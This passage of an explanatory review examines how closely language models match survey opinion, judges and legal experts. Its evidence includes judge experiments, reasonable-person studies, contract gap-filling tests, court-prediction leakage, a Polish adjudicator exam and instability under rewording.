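| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Using the local language made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, but even for GPT-5.4 it removed only about a fifth of the distance. Gemini's figure is less certain because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions.

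The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and small on trust in institutions and democracy. That should worry anyone who wants to use these prompts for advice, since outsiders already have fixed ideas about religion and gender in Egypt or India. A model can get closer to the survey average by applying a stereotype that is right on average. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, reports that in the 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues, naming a country or translating the question brought limited improvement and often added stereotypes.

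An Egyptian woman who asks whether to leave her husband may disagree with most Egyptians about divorce. If the model gives her the majority's answer because she mentioned Cairo, it reflects Egyptian opinion more accurately but gives her worse advice. But if she asks how a court would divide her father's estate, ignoring the country would be a serious mistake, because it determines the law. The stereotype objection is therefore a good reason not to guess a person's values from her nationality, but a model should still consider the country when answering legal questions. It can also be asked to predict what most people in a country think, as long as nobody mistakes the prediction for advice.

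### Training on surveys and on raters from many countries

Developers can also tune a model directly on survey answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided the people in their three countries into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and tuned each model on the five groups it matched worst. This took fewer than 1,200 training examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Bielik's misalignment fell by 16.8%, and its match with all five groups improved. But the groups it matched worst, previously elderly Americans, were now elderly Chinese people. Correcting a model for one population can evidently worsen its match with another.

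A model can score higher after tuning on survey answers without having learned about values. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), tuning on World Values Survey answers improved the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on related tasks but made the instruction-tuned version worse. Both versions gave fewer invalid responses afterwards, so the base version's improvement may have come largely from learning to answer in the required format.

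Another option is to recruit raters in many countries. PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about chatbot conversations, has participants from 75 countries, though most of its text is in English. Aya provides example instructions and answers in many languages. Rystrøm and colleagues consider both promising but do not test whether training on them improves the cultural match. A developer who wanted a model to agree with judges in a particular country, such as Kenya, would still need to recruit judges there.

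The tuning experiments suggest that success depends on which answers raters are offered and on the balance of training examples. Bhatia and colleagues' results imply that using raters in Lagos will change a model little if the answers they choose between express the same values. The developer also has to offer answers that differ in the ways Nigerians and Americans differ. Liu and colleagues found that further supervised tuning on an evenly balanced set of examples could remove a model's existing preference for one group. With a common form of preference tuning, an even balance left most of the preference in place, and a strongly biased model needed a clear majority of examples from the other side.

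## Do models decide legal cases as judges and lawyers do?

In law, unlike in ethics, researchers have run experiments in which sitting judges and a language model decided the same case. The judges were all American, so the results cover only US courts.

### A war crimes appeal in four versions

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested whether judges' decisions depend more on the law or on their feelings about a defendant. They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal. They had adapted the appeal from a real war crimes case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). They wrote briefs that focused on a single, easily understood legal issue.

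Each judge saw one of four versions of the file. The lower court's decision was either consistent with precedent or not, and the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic. His portrayal had no legal relevance. If the judges simply followed the law, the share who upheld the decision should have depended on the precedent and not on the defendant.

The precedent had no detectable effect, while the share of judges who upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

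With only about eight judges per version, these numbers are rough. The 45-point gap amounts to about seven judges' decisions, and a simple calculation puts the true gap anywhere between about 15 and 75 points. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the precedent, which Spamann and Klöhn had deliberately made weak. (Spamann has since tested judges in seven jurisdictions.)

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports the same experiment with 91 students from elite US law schools. The students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy. Spamann and Klöhn concluded that students can't replace judges in studies of legal reasoning.

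### A model that decides like a student

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, so it behaved like the students and unlike the judges. They then tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like a human judge, but none worked. They call the model a formalist, meaning it decides by legal rules and precedent, without regard to sympathy or consequences.

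In an April 2026 lecture, Posner suggested that this is because models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, and have no access to the motives behind the decisions, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* For example, a model trained on the written reasons of the judges in the 2016 experiment would see a great deal about precedent and nothing about the defendant's character, which better predicted their decisions. Law students also learn largely from published opinions, which may be why they and the model behaved alike.

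That explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't test it. Tuning may also lead a model to treat any legal question as an instruction to apply the law. GPT-4o's training text may also have included the 2016 study, whose abstract describes the defendant's characteristics as legally irrelevant. If so, the model could have learned from it which details to ignore.

### A perfect score and 52% agreement

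Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, repeats an experiment that had more judges and a more ordinary case than the one in their first study. The original experiment, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. Someone offers a friend a ride and the friend is hurt in a crash, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*

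The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim, which lawyers call a choice-of-law question. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and which state the judge was supposed to be sitting in. They varied the judge's state because one state used a fixed rule for such questions and the other a flexible standard. A rule might say that the law of the place of the accident always applies, while a standard might call for the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, so the judge has to weigh where the accident happened against where the driver and the passenger live.

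GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose the legally correct state in every run, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, also from 2025, made no errors either, but some of the other models tested did. Posner and Saran see a trend towards strict formalism in newer models.

This perfect score gives GPT-5 a very low agreement rate with the judges. There are only two possible answers, so a model that is always correct agrees with a judge exactly when the judge is correct, which is 52% of the time. More generally, suppose that a model is correct in a share *p* of cases and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the judges' mistakes. It agrees with a judge when both are right or both are wrong:

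agreement = 0.52 × *p* + 0.48 × (1 − *p*)

A model that is always right about the law would agree with these judges in 52% of cases, a coin toss in 50%, and a model that is always wrong in 48%. Agreement with these judges is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well a model knows the law. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would also be low. If the law favoured each state in half of the cases, chance agreement with GPT-5 would be 50%, and kappa would be (0.52 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.04.

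The judges would often have disagreed with one another too. If 52% of them were correct in every version of the case, two judges given the same version would agree about 50% of the time (0.52² + 0.48²). GPT-5 would therefore match a typical judge slightly more often than another judge would. Its agreement rate is low because the judges disagree, and no model could do much better without knowing which judge to imitate.

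### Mistakes or good judgement?

Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann had done. They acknowledge that the term "error" may be unfair to judges who were applying the flexible standard, because a judge who departs from its most obvious reading may be properly using the discretion it allows.

One interpretation of the results is that the judges made mistakes and the model didn't. On this view, the model's formalism is an advantage, because people in the same legal position get the same result whether or not the judge likes them. Kieffaber (2026) takes this argument further in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*. He imagines a new nation that can adopt an AI judge, and argues that anyone who finds the prospect dystopian can't be a textualist (someone who holds that judges should apply the words of a law as written). In his view, predictability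 is textualism's only aim, and the AI judge would be far more predictable than any existing legal system. Objections that it would sometimes reach bad results are moral arguments, which he thinks a textualist isn't entitled to make.

Many textualists would reject his first premise. They also defend their method by arguing that elected legislators, not judges, should make the law, but that leaves open who or what should apply it. Predictability is also a weak standard, since a judge who refused every asylum application would meet it.

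The other interpretation is that judges depart from rules when the rules give bad results, and that a good legal system needs them to. Posner leans toward this view. In his lecture, he pointed out that law students are formalists too and asked whether his audience would want them as judges. People who have just learned the rules tend to apply them rigidly, and experience may teach a judge when a rule doesn't suit the case.

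The experiments offer little support for this more flattering account. If the judges in the accident case had departed from the law out of compassion, their decisions should have varied with how sympathetic the parties were, but Klerman and Spamann found no evidence of that. If the judges had been using the discretion that a standard allows, they should have followed the law much more closely under the fixed rule. They followed it only somewhat more often, and the difference was not statistically significant. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said that judges in this experiment sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Many of the departures were therefore probably simple errors. The judges were working under a time limit on a technical question that a clerk would often have researched for them in real life.

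In the war crimes case, sympathy for the defendant did affect the judges' decisions, but it is hard to see this as wise. The defendant's portrayal had no bearing on the legal issue, so the judges were treating likeable and unlikeable defendants differently when their legal position was the same.

Still, neither experiment is a good test of whether judges know when to bend a rule, because neither case centred on a rule with a plainly unjust result. A better test would be a case in which a tenant files her appeal a day late because she was in hospital. Researchers could give judges and models pairs of cases under the same deadline, one with a good excuse and one without, and ask a second panel of judges which extensions they would defend. If the judges extended the deadline only for the tenant with the good excuse and the panel approved, GPT-5's strict compliance would be a failure to match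 expert judgement.

### Questions of what is reasonable

Some legal questions have no precise rule for a formalist to follow. For example, a shop has to clear up a spill within a reasonable time, but no statute sets a number of minutes. In many such cases the law relies on the judgement of ordinary people, often through a jury, so theirs is the proper comparison for a model's judgement.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated three published studies of lay people's judgements, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions by models. Law textbooks say that someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. The judgements of both lay people and models depended more on whether the person did what others normally do. Like lay people, the models rated hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair. So models don't always follow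 textbook rules. But some of the original studies' results may have been in the models' training text.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They put each question 20 times to each of 26 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The models had to give a number without any reasoning.

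The human respondents were 500 lay people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. About half gave the reasonable quantity and the rest gave the ideal one, so each comparison with the models involves at most about 250 people. The researchers don't state which country the respondents lived in, though the study's categories for ethnicity and education are American. Of those who gave reasonable quantities, about 74% were white and 59% had at least a bachelor's degree. They completed the survey in less than seven minutes on average, far less time than a jury would spend on one of these questions.

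Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally tracked human judgements. On some questions, such as how many weeks a building project may run late, they found no significant difference between the models' answers and the human ones. The table shows six questions on which the median answers differed, in ways that Patel and colleagues think may favour governments or companies.

| Reasonable quantity | People | Models |
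|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

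Patel and colleagues write that the models' average answer was not wildly different from people's on any question. That is hard to reconcile with the figures for detention, where the models' answer is nine times as long as people's. The researchers also caution that they didn't design the questions to detect a bias towards governments or companies.

The models' answers usually varied less than people's. Patel and colleagues measured the typical distance between an answer and the median. For the price of a permit to hold a demonstration in a park, this distance was $75 for people and zero for the models, most of which gave $50. The study lists this measure for 22 questions. The models' answers varied less than people's on 13 of them, equally on four and more on five. Immigrant detention was one of the five, with a typical distance of 60 days for the models and 8 days for people.

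Nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models may have been repeating real rules. California's statute treats 24 hours as reasonable notice in most cases, and federal law generally gives the US government 90 days to deport someone after a final order. If so, the models were formalist even here, giving the statutory number when the question called for a judgement about what is reasonable. This would also explain part of the apparent bias towards government, because legislators wrote those limits.

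Such uniformity would matter on a jury, because twelve copies of a model that all give "24 hours" as a reasonable delay would have no disagreement to resolve. When jurors start with different ideas of a reasonable delay, they have to argue about it, and the argument may bring out something that most of them had missed.

The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the average similarity was 0.702 for white respondents and 0.686 for the rest. The study could not compare people from different countries, whose ideas of a reasonable delay or fee probably vary more.

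### Recovering a hidden contract term

Judgements of reasonableness can't be checked against an answer key, and critics say the same of legal interpretation in general. In 2024, Arbel and David Hoffman argued that language models could help courts interpret contracts. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein replied in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that no experiment can show whether a model's interpretations are correct, because nobody has access to a "ground truth" about legal meaning. If a model and a judge read a clause differently, no third source can settle which is right.

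Arbel and Hoffman responded in August 2026 with *Generative Gap Filling*, which tests readers on questions with known answers. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four outcomes, which the researchers could check against the hidden clause.

One contract was between a talent agency and a rapper. They dispute whether the agency is still owed its commission after the rapper slips and injures himself shortly before a concert and has to cancel. Under the hidden clause, the agency is owed the commission even if the show doesn't take place, unless its own gross negligence was the cause. Another contract was an injured worker's fee agreement with his lawyers, and the third committed a tea company to buying its bottles from one manufacturer.

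The 465 lay readers chose the right outcome 55% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Law students did slightly better. The 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, scored 59%, but their advantage over the other readers was not statistically significant. Six models averaged 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 100%, and GLM 5.1 scored lowest, at 70%. The others were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6.

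A follow-up question tested whether readers had also worked out the details of the clause, such as the exception for gross negligence. About 26% of people answered both questions correctly, compared with 54% of the models' runs. The models' weak point was the bottle contract. In 84 runs they correctly said that the tea company must pay for surplus bottles, but they never chose the right price.

The models' score of 88% measures how often they were right, not how often they agreed with lawyers, who scored 59%. If both scores applied to the same set of questions, the models and the lawyers would agree on between 47% and 71% of them. The minimum assumes that one is right wherever the other is wrong. As with the accident case, a model that is right more often than the experts can't also match them closely.

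### How much came from the contract?

A model might do well on this test because it knows what such contracts usually say. Arbel and Hoffman checked this by giving the models only the contract's title and the questions. Average accuracy fell from 88% to 68%, still far above the 25% that guessing would give. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the particular contract. These proportions varied widely between contracts. Without the text, the models did just as well on the lawyers' fee agreement but fell almost to chance on the rapper's contract.

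The researchers also rewrote the contracts to favour the other side. The models often failed to adjust, and their accuracy fell to 60%.

A larger test with 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026, had similar results. The models recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time. They were right in about 94% of cases when the clause was what the law or the market would normally provide, and in about 60% when it was unusual. These two figures are less certain because a model sorted the clauses into normal and unusual. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, and all six were wrong about the same five contracts. If several models gave a court the same answer, their agreement would therefore be less reassuring than the court might think, especially about an unusual deal.

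Lawyers had a similar weakness. They did worse than lay readers on the bottle contract because many assumed that the tea company owed money only for signed purchase orders. That is common, but these parties had agreed that the manufacturer could also rely on forecasts. Knowing normal practice helps both lawyers and models interpret most contracts, but it misleads them when the terms are unusual.

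### What the answer key can settle

The test answers part of the objection. A reader predicts part of a document from the rest, and researchers can check the prediction against what the two parties wrote and signed. They don't have to decide first whether judges, juries or professors are the best interpreters. In principle, researchers could use the same method on wills, treaties and patents.

But the wording of a clause can leave its meaning unclear. The bottle clause covers stock that the manufacturer holds because of an order or forecast, and lets the manufacturer charge for that stock if, among other things, it has been held for more than three months. Arbel and Hoffman marked "yes, because the company gave a forecast" as correct and "yes, because the bottles have been held for an extended period" as wrong. They admit that the second answer is tempting and that the clause is awkwardly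 worded. A reader could reasonably think the clause requires both conditions. Arbel and Hoffman therefore had to interpret the clause to write the answer key, which is the problem Grimmelmann and colleagues raised.

A hidden clause is also different from a missing one. The drafters of the rapper's contract knew the clause was there, and they wrote in another section that a cancellation doesn't affect the agency's right to commission. A real gap may leave no such traces. Arbel and Hoffman distinguish three reasons for a gap. The parties may have agreed on the point but thought it not worth writing down, they may never have thought about it, or they may have disagreed and left it out so they could sign. The test is most relevant to the first case and somewhat relevant to the second. In the third, the parties had no agreement to recover, so a confident prediction from a model would be misleading.

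Courts also decide questions that predictions can't settle. Even if a model correctly works out that a contract takes an injured worker's whole settlement in fees, a judge must still decide whether to enforce it. Statutes are more difficult, because hundreds of legislators may have voted for the same words with different aims. Arbel and Hoffman propose that judges still decide cases, but that parties submit models' predictions as evidence, disclose the model and the prompt, and let the other side challenge the result.

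## How well do models match courts and legal experts in different countries?

All the judges Posner and Saran compared with GPT-4o and GPT-5 were American. A model that disagrees with American judges might agree with French or Indian ones, so it matters how much judges differ between countries.

### One appeal, seven countries

*Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the American experiment's war crimes appeal to six more countries. In all, 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States spent up to 55 minutes on the case file. They had to decide whether a general who gave an army substantial help, knowing that it committed war crimes, was guilty of aiding those crimes even if he hadn't directed the help specifically at them.

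Many scholars believe that common-law and civil-law lawyers think differently. Common law, used in England and its former colonies, relies heavily on past decisions, while civil law, used in most other countries, relies mainly on codes. Written judgments from the two systems look different, but a judgment contains only the reasons that a judge chooses to give. To test whether the thinking differs too, Spamann and colleagues recorded which document each judge had on screen at every moment.

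They turned each session into a sequence of 500 steps. The distance between two judges was the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other. Suppose one judge reads the facts (F), the briefs (B), the trial judgment (T) and the precedent (P) in the order FFBBTP, and another in the order FBBTPP. Deleting an F and adding a P turns one into the other, so the distance is 2. The researchers then calculated

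share explained by country = (total variation − variation within countries) / total variation

The share of variation that lies between countries was 0.04. Random groups of the same sizes would average about 0.02, and none of 100,000 random regroupings reached 0.04. The differences between countries are therefore real but small, and most of the variation is between judges from the same country.

Dividing the judges into common-law and civil-law groups explained less than 0.01 of the variation. India and the United States were the only common-law countries in the sample, and five of the other 20 possible pairs of countries differed more from the remaining countries than this pair did. American judges spent the smallest share of their time on the statute and Indian judges the second largest, so pooling them as "common-law judges" would average two quite different groups.

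Each judge also received one of several precedents at random. The strongest precedent against the conviction was the tribunal's real decision on the same facts, with the names changed. Judges who saw it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who saw a precedent supporting the conviction. Portraying the defendant as a remorseful Croat or a hateful Serb nationalist made a difference of nine points. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The earlier American results, which are part of this sample, showed a 45-point gap between the two defendants, so those results are evidently a poor guide to judges elsewhere.

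The published version, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), has the subtitle "No Precedent Effects, No Common/Civil Law Differences", which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. The results are statistically consistent with a precedent raising the share of judges who uphold the conviction from about 78% to about 93%. Chinese judges, analysed separately, did respond to precedent.

The experiment also shows how often experts agree with each other. Of the judges, 81% upheld the conviction, so two chosen at random would agree about 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²). The researchers also asked the judges what proportion of their colleagues had decided as they did. The average answer was also about 69%, with national averages from 64% to 76%, so the judges seem to have known how much they agreed.

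All the judges applied the same international statute, which the researchers chose because it was neutral between countries. The small differences are therefore not evidence about cases where national laws conflict, such as the earlier example of an estate that English and Islamic rules divide differently.

### Predicting a court's decision

Experiments with judges are expensive, so most researchers compare models with decisions that courts have already published. In legal judgment prediction, a model predicts a court's decision from the facts of the case. Aletras and colleagues did this in 2016 for the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights. They used a simple system based on short sequences of words.

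The facts in such studies usually come from the judgment. At the European Court, staff draft the statement of facts during the proceedings but finalise it only after the judges have decided. Someone who knows the outcome may emphasise the facts that support it, even without meaning to mislead. For example, the court might describe the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts when it doesn't. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the outcome has got into the text the model uses to predict it.

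T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that the layout of the documents could also reveal the outcome. They trained a small BERT-type language model on about 7,000 cases. About 2,600 of these were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on procedural or formal grounds, and the dataset labelled them "no violation". In inadmissible cases, the facts nearly always began with a standard sentence saying who represented the applicant. In other cases, this information was in an earlier section that the dataset left out. The paragraph numbering began in that earlier section, so the facts started at a higher number.

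The model scored 81 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight. When the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51, about as good as tossing a coin. After they retrained it on cases without paragraph numbers, it scored 83, but it still relied on other cues. For example, inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case where the court had found a violation could reverse the prediction.

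To remove more of these cues, the researchers trained simple decision trees to find the words that best predicted the outcome. An expert on the court picked out the ones with no legal relevance. The researchers then added components that used the model's internal numbers to detect these words, the length of the text and the country concerned, and trained the model to make this detection fail. The model still scored about 82.

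They also checked whether the model relied on the same paragraphs as an expert. The expert had marked as relevant about 30% of the paragraphs the original model relied on most, compared with 28% of paragraphs chosen at random. After the corrections, the figure was 34%. A model can therefore predict the court's decisions fairly well while relying on very different parts of the case from an expert. It is unknown how often a second expert would have marked the same paragraphs, so it is unclear how much higher the figure should be.

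This kind of model was much weaker than the ones people now consult. A modern model is less likely to rely on paragraph numbers, because it hasn't learned from thousands of examples in this layout. But if the case is old, its training data may include the judgment itself, which would be worse. The safest test uses documents that the parties filed before the decision, in cases decided after the model's training ended. Medvedeva and colleagues, cited by T.Y.S.S and colleagues, call this forecasting and found it harder than predicting from texts written afterwards.

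### Appeals in China

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested models from 2025 on Chinese appeals. It paired 7,351 first-instance judgments from 2021–2024 with the decisions on appeal. Each model received the original judgment and any new facts from the appeal, then had to write an appeal judgment affirming or reversing the original decision. The test had 500 affirmed and 500 reversed cases, so always affirming would score 50%.

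Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the outcome correctly in 66.5% of cases and Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, in 61.4%. Yang and colleagues also divided the work among copies of Qwen3-235B, as a court might, with separate steps to identify the disputed issues, find the relevant law, predict the outcome and write the judgment. This raised its score to 67.2%. Two models adapted to Chinese law scored 35% and 37%, which is worse than random guessing, so they probably often failed to give a usable verdict.

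The two outcomes were equally common, so Gemini's Cohen's kappa was 0.33. The model would look worse on an ordinary caseload, because the appeal courts affirmed 89.3% of decisions in the full collection. If Gemini were right 66.5% of the time on both kinds of case, it would correctly reverse about 71 decisions and wrongly reverse about 299 out of 1,000 ordinary appeals. A rule that affirmed every decision would agree with the appeal courts far more often.

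Even these scores may be too high, because Yang and colleagues took the new facts from the appeal judgment, as the European studies did. A court that reverses a decision because of a new document has good reason to describe that document in detail, so the description may reveal the outcome.

Appeals are a hard test for a model, but judges may also disagree on them. When an appeal court reverses a decision, at least two sets of judges have read largely the same file and reached different conclusions. The 10.7% reversal rate is only a rough measure of that disagreement, because the losing party chooses whether to appeal, and an appeal court may uphold a decision it wouldn't have made itself.

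### Saudi judgments and the limits of comparison

*Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah, 2025) used Arabic judgments from Saudi Arabia's commercial courts. The models received the court's reasons as well as the facts, so despite its title, the study doesn't test whether a model can predict an outcome from the facts alone. In one example, an investor wanted back the money she had put into a fruit-import business. The reasons given to the model already stated that the company must repay the sum plus lawyers' fees, so the model only had to turn this into a formal ruling.

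The researchers tested two small models from 2024, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a version of each on 3,752 judgments. They measured how closely the wording of each model-written ruling resembled the court's, and used Llama 3.1 8B to rate the rulings on qualities such as clarity and coherence. The trained version of Llama 3.1 8B got the highest average rating, 7.4 out of 10, so the top-rated model was a version of the one that did the rating.

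Neither measure shows how often the models reached the court's decision. "The court orders the company to repay 120,000 riyals" and "The court does not order the company to repay 120,000 riyals" share nearly all their words but describe opposite outcomes for the investor.

Ranking the European, Chinese and Saudi results would therefore be a mistake, because the differences between them do not show that one country's judges are easier for a model to match. The Strasbourg score of 82 comes from a model trained on thousands of the same court's cases, many of them inadmissible, while Gemini, a general-purpose model, scored 66.5% on appeals alone. The Saudi result comes from a different task, rating the style of a ruling.

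Switzerland is a better place to study the effect of language because its Federal Supreme Court applies the same federal law in German, French and Italian. In 2021, researchers released a collection of about 85,000 of the court's cases for judgment prediction. Most are in German and relatively few are in Italian. If a model trained on the collection did worse in Italian, researchers would need to check whether the shortage of Italian examples explained the result before attributing it to the language or the judges.

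### An examination for Polish adjudicators

Examiners can judge a model's legal reasoning as well as its verdict. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and applicants must sit an examination in which they answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 examination, and the official jury marked their written judgments.

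The team hadn't seen the questions beforehand and worked within the same time limits as the human candidates. The models could search statutes, commentaries and earlier decisions, whereas the candidates relied on what they knew. The researchers also had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, mark the judgments using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Knowledge test | Written judgment, marked by the jury | Written judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
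|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37/100 | 88/100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30/100 | 90/100 |
| Bielik 11B v2.6 | 70% | 8/100 | 85/100 |

Karp and colleagues call the models' results on the knowledge test satisfactory, but the committee had expected more than 90%. Claude's score is misleadingly low because rate limits left the team time to ask it only 30 questions, of which it got 20 right.

None of the three models passed the written judgment, which required at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. The jury gave all three zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. Claude cited provisions that don't exist. GPT-4.1 wrote in a convincing legal style but addressed a problem that wasn't in the case. Bielik, a much smaller model trained mainly on Polish text, dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. On the multiple-choice questions, however, it had done almost as well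 as GPT-4.1.

The jury considered Claude's decision largely correct, despite the poor reasoning behind it. A study that compared only outcomes would probably have counted this case as agreement with the experts. In the examination, how the candidate applied the law mattered much more than the decision, and it is closer to what lawyers mean by competence. For the company that wins or loses the contract, though, the decision matters most.

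The models made far fewer mistakes on routine checks. In a separate test on about 100 cases, GPT-4.1 was almost always right about matters such as when a company had filed its appeal and whether it had paid the correct fee. Karp and colleagues also report that earlier models did well on the multiple-choice part of Brazil's bar exam but badly on the written part. A high score on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model can write a sound judgment.

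The Polish result comes from one written case and one attempt per model. The jury also seems to have known that it was grading AI models, which may have made it stricter. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. These might pass the examination, but they would need to be tested.

GPT-4o may be an unreliable substitute for researchers who can't afford a jury. It gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the jury gave zero. Its scores for the best and worst judgments were only five points apart, compared with 29 points for the jury.

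Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark the Chinese appeal judgments, and found that its scores correlated strongly with those of four legal experts on 50 cases. This suggests that the model ranks the judgments much as the experts do, but a correlation can't show that a judgment is good enough to pass.

### The same cases for experts and models

None of the studies described here put the same cases to experts from several countries and to a current model. The seven-country experiment comes closest. Its materials and nearly all its data are public, so anyone could give the same file to a model in each country's language and compare the model's decisions with those of the 299 judges.

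The comparison would be easy to run but not very informative. A model could agree with the judges 81% of the time just by always upholding the conviction. It might also recognise the case and repeat the real tribunal's 2013 decision to overturn the conviction, which would contradict most of the judges.

A better test would use several new cases, because a single appeal can't show whether a model and a judge differ generally or only about war crimes. The cases should be close enough that a country's own judges disagree about them. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) argue that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, plausibly show how judges decide in court. Each judge should therefore receive a full file and give reasons, as in the seven-country experiment. The model should get the same documents, and several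 judges in each country should decide every case.

Some cases should include a rule that everyone must apply, so that any differences come from how people judge and not from national law. Others should depend on each country's own law. For these, the researchers could vary the country and the language separately, as with the earlier moral cases, for example by giving the model a French inheritance dispute in both French and Arabic.

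A comparison with religious jurists would need a similar design, with the panel divided by tradition instead of nationality. Muftis, the Muslim jurists who give opinions on religious law, may disagree because the Sunni schools of law differ on some important questions. The Hanafi school generally allows an adult woman to contract her own marriage, while the Shafi'i school requires a guardian to contract it for her. Rabbis also differ by tradition, as Sephardi communities generally allow rice at Passover and Ashkenazi tradition forbids it. The researchers would therefore have to state the person's tradition in each case.

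The study wouldn't need a huge number of experts. If 50 judges in a country each decided ten cases, the researchers would have 500 decisions to compare with the model's. An agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, or somewhat more because each judge's ten decisions aren't independent. Recruitment would probably be the hardest part. Spamann and colleagues found their judges at professional training seminars, but couldn't get access to suitable ones in England and Spain.

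## Does a model give the same verdict when the wording, the arguments or the model changes?

Even a study with judges from several countries would prove little if the model's verdicts depended on how the researchers happened to phrase the cases. Suppose a judge and a model both dismiss the late appeal of the tenant who was in hospital. If the model would have heard the appeal had the file called her "the appellant" instead of "the tenant", they agreed only by luck. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann and colleagues compare such results to a consumer survey in which the interviewer asks one person questions made up on the spot.

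Instability also limits how closely a model can match anyone. Suppose researchers put every case to a model in two versions that mean the same thing, and each case has two possible verdicts. Where the model changes its verdict, only one of its answers can match the expert's. Its average agreement rate therefore can't be higher than

maximum agreement = 1 − (share of verdicts that change) / 2

A model that changes 20% of its verdicts can agree with an expert at most 90% of the time.

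A verdict may change by chance, because a model picks its words partly at random. It may also change because someone rewords the question, one side has a better advocate, or the court switches to another model. A single comparison with an expert isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

### Asking again in other words

Chance alone can change a model's verdict. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that when models graded pieces of writing, their ratings had low agreement between runs of the same prompt. Researchers can turn off the randomness in a model's output so that it always gives the same rating, but in these tests that lowered its agreement with human raters. The tests didn't involve moral or legal cases, but they show that a repeatable answer isn't necessarily closer to human judgement.

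The best-known test of wording is legal scholar Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Arbel and Hoffman had tested whether models interpreted contracts consistently, using five scenarios and 20 machine-written paraphrases of each prompt. Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of the same five scenarios. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), by Purushothama, Min and colleagues, he found that the models were unreliable when the wording changed, in ways that differed between models.

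With 2,000 wordings per question, a researcher can estimate the share of answers on each side to within about two percentage points. The small number of questions is a bigger problem than sampling error, because five contract scenarios can't show how often a model's answer to an ordinary legal question would change.

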